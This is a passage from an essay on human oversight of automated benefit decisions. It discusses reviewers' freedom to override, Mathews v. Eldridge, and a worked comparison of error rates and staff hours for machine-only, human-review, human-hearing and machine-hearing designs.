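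**Power to disagree without penalty.** Written authority to override is of little use if each override brings the reviewer an hour of paperwork or a bad appraisal. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American bills, asks what pressure workers face to accept a recommendation and whether they may reject it. McClune argues that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. An agency can compare the time it takes to agree with the time it takes to disagree, and look at what happened to reviewers who often disagreed.

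If the records show that nobody was ever penalised for an override, the workplace may be tolerant, or everyone may be too afraid to override. Anonymous interviews can help distinguish the two. Reviewers should still face scrutiny, since someone who can override for any reason can favour people they like. The agency can examine overrides and agreements equally often, so that disagreeing doesn't attract extra scrutiny.

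**Reasons written by the reviewer.** Someone who has judged a case should be able to say why the outcome was right for this person. Standard phrases that would fit any file are a warning sign. But well-written, specific reasons are no longer good evidence of human thought, because a language model can produce them in seconds. Pasquale raises this problem for American administrative law, which relies heavily on officials' reasons, because those reasons may now come from AI instead of the responsible staff. Reasons that a person did write can also mislead. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy swayed the judges, but none of them mentioned it. Badly written reasons don't prove that the review was careless either, since some careful reviewers write badly.

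An agency can ask reviewers to note the main reason for their decision before they see the machine's draft. It can also choose a few cases at random and ask the reviewer about them in person a few days later, with the file open but the draft hidden. A reviewer who considered a claimant's hospital letter, for example, should be able to explain why it did or didn't matter. This takes more time than counting overrides, but it tests whether the person who signed the decision can answer for it.

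## A worked example: 10,000 benefit claims

An agency choosing among these human roles will want to know what each one costs and who pays. American courts ask a similar question when they decide how much procedure the state owes someone, using a method from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a Virginia state agency reviewed medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire and concluded that he could work again. He replied in writing to its tentative finding, but he could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped, and a decision then took 10 to 11 months. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* had held for people on welfare.

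The Court disagreed. It said that judges should consider three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the public interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would need.

Disability benefits don't depend on need, so the Court expected most recipients to have something else to live on while they waited. Decisions about eligibility rested mainly on doctors' reports, which the Court thought an official could judge well enough on paper. Hearings would also be expensive, and the Court warned that the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called the point about other income speculative and noted that Eldridge had lost his home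 and furniture, and that his whole family had to sleep in one bed.

The three factors leave out the claimant's interest in being heard. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), the law professor Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court for attending to questions of technique instead of value. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero explain in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* that Mashaw objected that the formula aims only at accuracy and ignores how much people value a chance to speak.

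Lawson and colleagues partly defend the Court. The three factors came from the government's brief, which stressed accuracy because the government expected to win on that point. They think the Court meant only to give lawyers a common vocabulary for arguing about fairness. They also think nobody could use the factors to calculate an answer, because the factors have no common scale. But later courts treated the factors as a test, and Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, describe it as a utilitarian framework that still governs.

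### What reversal rates show

Both sides in *Mathews* cited figures on how often the agency reversed its own decisions. Of the people who took their case to a hearing, 58.6% won. But most people never got that far, and the agency reversed only 12.2% of all its refusals. About three-quarters of those reversals came from a second look at the file, which typically took two months. Excluding those reversals, the rate was 3.3%. The Court gave all these figures little weight because claimants could add evidence at every stage. In 30–40% of appealed cases, they had a new medical examination.

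The pattern is similar now. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Social Security Administration approved 36% of disability claims on initial review, 16% of those it reconsidered and 50% of those that reached a hearing, according to the law firm Nick Ortiz Law. Chronicle Legal, which compiles the agency's data, reports a 57.6% success rate at hearings for the year to July 2026, though it evidently counts a different set of cases. A reversal doesn't prove the first decision was wrong. DisabilitySecrets' *What Are My Chances of Winning a Social Security Disability Appeal?* points out that many applicants' health gets worse while they wait.

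The numbers in this example are invented but of a realistic kind. In the design with human hearings, 38% of hearings reverse a refusal, which is between the real rates for reconsideration and for hearings. The least certain numbers are for how often a hearing reaches the right answer, because official statistics count only approvals. To count right answers, someone would have to establish independently who was eligible.

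### Four designs

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 6,000 of them are eligible. A machine decides every claim. It wrongly refuses 500 eligible people and wrongly pays 300 ineligible ones, so it makes 800 errors. It rightly refuses the other 3,700 ineligible people, which brings total refusals to 4,200.

**Design A** leaves the machine alone. There are 800 errors, and officials spend no time on individual claims.

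**Design B** has an official review every claim for 20 minutes, which takes 10,000 × 20 ÷ 60 = 3,333 hours. The officials override 600 decisions, and 40% of the overrides correct an error. They therefore remove 240 errors and add 360, which leaves 800 − 240 + 360 = 920 errors. Review increases the number of errors because fewer than half of the overrides are right, as the override formula predicts.

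**Design C** offers a 90-minute hearing with a human official to anyone who has been refused and asks for one. Hearings are requested by 400 of the 500 people wrongly refused and 800 of the 3,700 rightly refused. The 1,200 hearings take 1,800 hours, and the official decides 85% of the cases in each group correctly.

- Of the 400 eligible people, 340 win and 60 lose. With the 100 who never asked, that leaves 160 wrongful refusals.
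- Of the 800 ineligible people, 680 lose and 120 win. With the machine's original 300, that makes 420 wrongful grants.

The total is 580 errors.

**Design D** is the same except that a machine conducts the hearings. It listens to the claimant, asks questions and can change the decision, and it is right 88% of the time. Of the 400 eligible people, 352 win and 48 lose, which brings the total of wrongful refusals to 148. Of the 800 ineligible people, 96 win, which brings the total of wrongful grants to 396. Design D therefore makes 544 errors and uses almost no staff time.

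| Design | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: machine alone | 500 | 300 | 800 | 0 |
| B: official reviews every claim | 560 | 360 | 920 | 3,333 |
| C: human hearing on request, 85% right | 160 | 420 | 580 | 1,800 |
| D: machine hearing on request, 88% right | 148 | 396 | 544 | Almost none |
| C again, with hearings 90% right | 140 | 380 | 520 | 1,800 |

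(The split for B assumes that officials override equal numbers of refusals and grants, and are right equally often about both.)

C does much better than B with about half the staff time, largely because eligible people are more likely to ask for a hearing. Only 12% of the people refused are eligible, compared with a third of those who ask for a hearing. An official who turned down all 1,200 people would be right two-thirds of the time but would correct none of the 800 errors, so hearings have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve on Design A.

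The success rate at hearings would tell the agency little about this. C reverses 460 refusals, but 120 of those reversals are mistakes.

### The price of a human listener

D is the better choice both on accuracy and under the *Mathews* formula, because claimants have the same amount at stake in C and D, while D makes fewer mistakes and takes fewer hours of work. An agency that chooses C accepts 36 more errors and 1,800 more hours of work for every 10,000 claims, or three more errors and 150 more hours for every 100 people who get a human listener.

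Governments usually excuse a less accurate procedure by saying that a more accurate one would cost too much, and this is often reasonable. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks how much accuracy people are entitled to if they are not entitled to the most accurate trial regardless of cost. But C is both less accurate and more expensive than D, so its defenders can't appeal to savings. They need either evidence that human hearings have some other good effect or an intrinsic reason for holding them.

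D also gives people a hearing, so a defender of C has to say what a human listener adds and why that justifies the extra errors. A minister might say, "When the state refuses someone an income, that person should be able to put their case to a fellow citizen who understands what the refusal means. For every 100 people heard this way, we accept one more eligible person going without the benefit and two more ineligible people receiving it." This position is coherent, and it is easier to defend if losing the benefit means losing a home than if the benefit is a small supplement with fixed conditions.

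Someone with authority over the scheme should make this statement openly. An agency that keeps human hearings out of habit makes the same trade, but nobody has had to defend it. The minister should also say how many extra errors would be too many. If human hearings were right only 70% of the time, C would make 760 errors, 216 more than D.

The conflict disappears if the officials are a little more accurate. At 90% accuracy, 360 of the 400 eligible people win, and only 80 of the 800 ineligible people do. C then makes 520 errors, 24 fewer than D. People who care about accuracy and people who think claimants are owed a human listener can both support C, even if they disagree about whether claimants are owed one. They may still disagree about whether the time is well spent, because 1,800 hours for 24 errors is 75 hours per error. Someone who cares only about accuracy might rather spend the time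 finding faults in the machine. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that the *Mathews* formula is poorly suited to judging this option, since working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost. If 1,800 hours of repairs prevented 10 errors in each batch of 10,000 claims, they would look like a poor use of time after one batch, but after twenty they would have prevented 200 errors.

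C and D make the same number of errors when human hearings are right 88% of the time. So the agency should measure how accurate both kinds of hearing are before anyone argues about what claimants are owed. The study would have to be fairly large, because even with 1,200 hearings of each kind, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 2.7 percentage points, and a true gap of three points would be barely distinguishable from chance.

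### Who pays it

Of the 36 extra errors in C, 12 are wrongful refusals and 24 are wrongful grants. In the *Mathews* formula, the second factor covers wrongful refusals, while the third covers wrongful grants, because paying ineligible people is a public cost.

The 12 people wrongly refused lose by far the most. They qualify for an income and would have got it if the agency had used the more accurate hearings. Nobody can tell them this, because nobody knows who they are. The public pays the other costs. If the benefit is worth $6,000 a year and an hour of staff time costs $50, the 24 wrongful grants cost $144,000 a year and the hearings cost $90,000. If the programme's budget is fixed, some of that $234,000 will come from other claimants, as the Court warned.

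D makes fewer errors of both kinds than C, so it is more accurate however we weigh them. The weighting matters more when we compare C with A, the machine alone. C makes 340 fewer wrongful refusals than A but 120 more wrongful grants, so A would be better only if paying an ineligible person were more than about 2.8 times as bad as refusing an eligible one.

But this assumes that officials are equally accurate with both groups. Suppose they are more lenient, and decide 95% of eligible people's claims correctly but only 80% of ineligible people's. They are still right 85% of the time overall and C still makes 580 errors, but 120 are now wrongful refusals and 460 are wrongful grants. C refuses 28 fewer eligible people than D and pays 64 more ineligible people. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant now has an instrumental reason to prefer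 C. It isn't a strong reason to want a human, because the agency could probably make the machine more lenient too.

The 100 eligible people who never ask for a hearing lose out in both C and D. Marcus and colleagues argue that this is the central failure of American civil justice, where courts offer notice, a hearing and an appeal that millions of people without lawyers cannot use. Marcus and colleagues want judges to draw out the relevant facts themselves, and courts to monitor their error rates and redesign procedures that produce too many mistakes.

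Hearing everyone the agency refuses would take 6,300 hours and produce more errors than any of the four designs, though it seems more faithful to the reason if the state owes each of them a hearing. At 85% accuracy, 75 of the 500 eligible people would still lose, and 555 of the 3,700 ineligible people would win. With the machine's original 300 wrongful grants, that makes 930 errors. The true figure would probably be lower, since many of the people who don't ask for a hearing have hopeless claims that an official would easily recognise. Still, at that accuracy, extra hearings reduce errors only if more than 15% of the people who attend them are eligible, and among the 3,000 who didn't ask, only about 3% are. The agency could do better by contacting people whose refusal looks doubtful, such as those who failed to send in a document.

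### Letting the claimant choose

The agency could let each claimant choose between C and D, instead of deciding for everyone whether a human listener is worth the drawbacks. Huq similarly reads the European right as a broad opt-out from automated decisions.

Some evidence suggests that people would give up accuracy to have a human decide. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that someone chose a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised that chance by 28.5 points. An eligible claimant who chooses C over D gives up little by comparison, since the chance of losing the hearing rises from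 12% to 15%.

Wang and colleagues also found that people valued a right of appeal to a human about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, we would expect them to care more when there were more mistakes. This suggests an intrinsic reason, but people may have doubted that appeals would work well in a system that made many mistakes. The choices were hypothetical, appeals involved no delay or effort, and job seekers, unlike benefit claimants, can apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues caution that the figures are not exchange rates between accuracy and human involvement.

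Real claimants may choose differently. In the voice AI experiment, most applicants chose the machine as their interviewer. Suppose three-quarters of the claimants in each group do the same. Then 300 human hearings produce 45 errors and 900 machine hearings produce 108. Adding the 400 errors in claims that get no hearing brings the total to 553, nine more than D, and the human hearings take 450 hours instead of 1,800.

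The main advantage of this arrangement is that eligible people decide whether to accept a slightly higher risk of losing. A claimant who distrusts officials can avoid them, and one who wants to talk to a person can do so. The agency also learns how many people want a human enough to accept the risk.

However, the public pays when an ineligible person wins. Such a person has a 15% chance of winning before a human and a 12% chance before the machine, so anyone who suspects that they don't qualify has a reason to choose the human. Claimants also need information to choose well, so the agency would have to tell them how accurate each kind of hearing is, preferably for claims like theirs.

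Waiting times are a more serious problem. American disability hearings take 267 days on average, according to Chronicle Legal, while a machine could hear a claim on the day someone asks. People with savings could afford to wait for a human, but those without would often have to take the machine, so we couldn't infer from their choice that they were content with it. The agency could pay claimants while they wait, but the Court in *Mathews* expected that most people would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it was held. The agency could instead employ enough officials to keep the wait short, but it would have to pay for spare capacity because it couldn't know how many people would choose a human.

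Whether giving claimants a choice is enough also depends on which intrinsic reason applies. If the state owes the claimant a human hearing, the claimant can presumably decline it, just as people decline to appeal. If the reason is that citizens should be judged only by others who could stand in their place, one claimant's consent isn't enough, because the objection is to how the state governs everyone.
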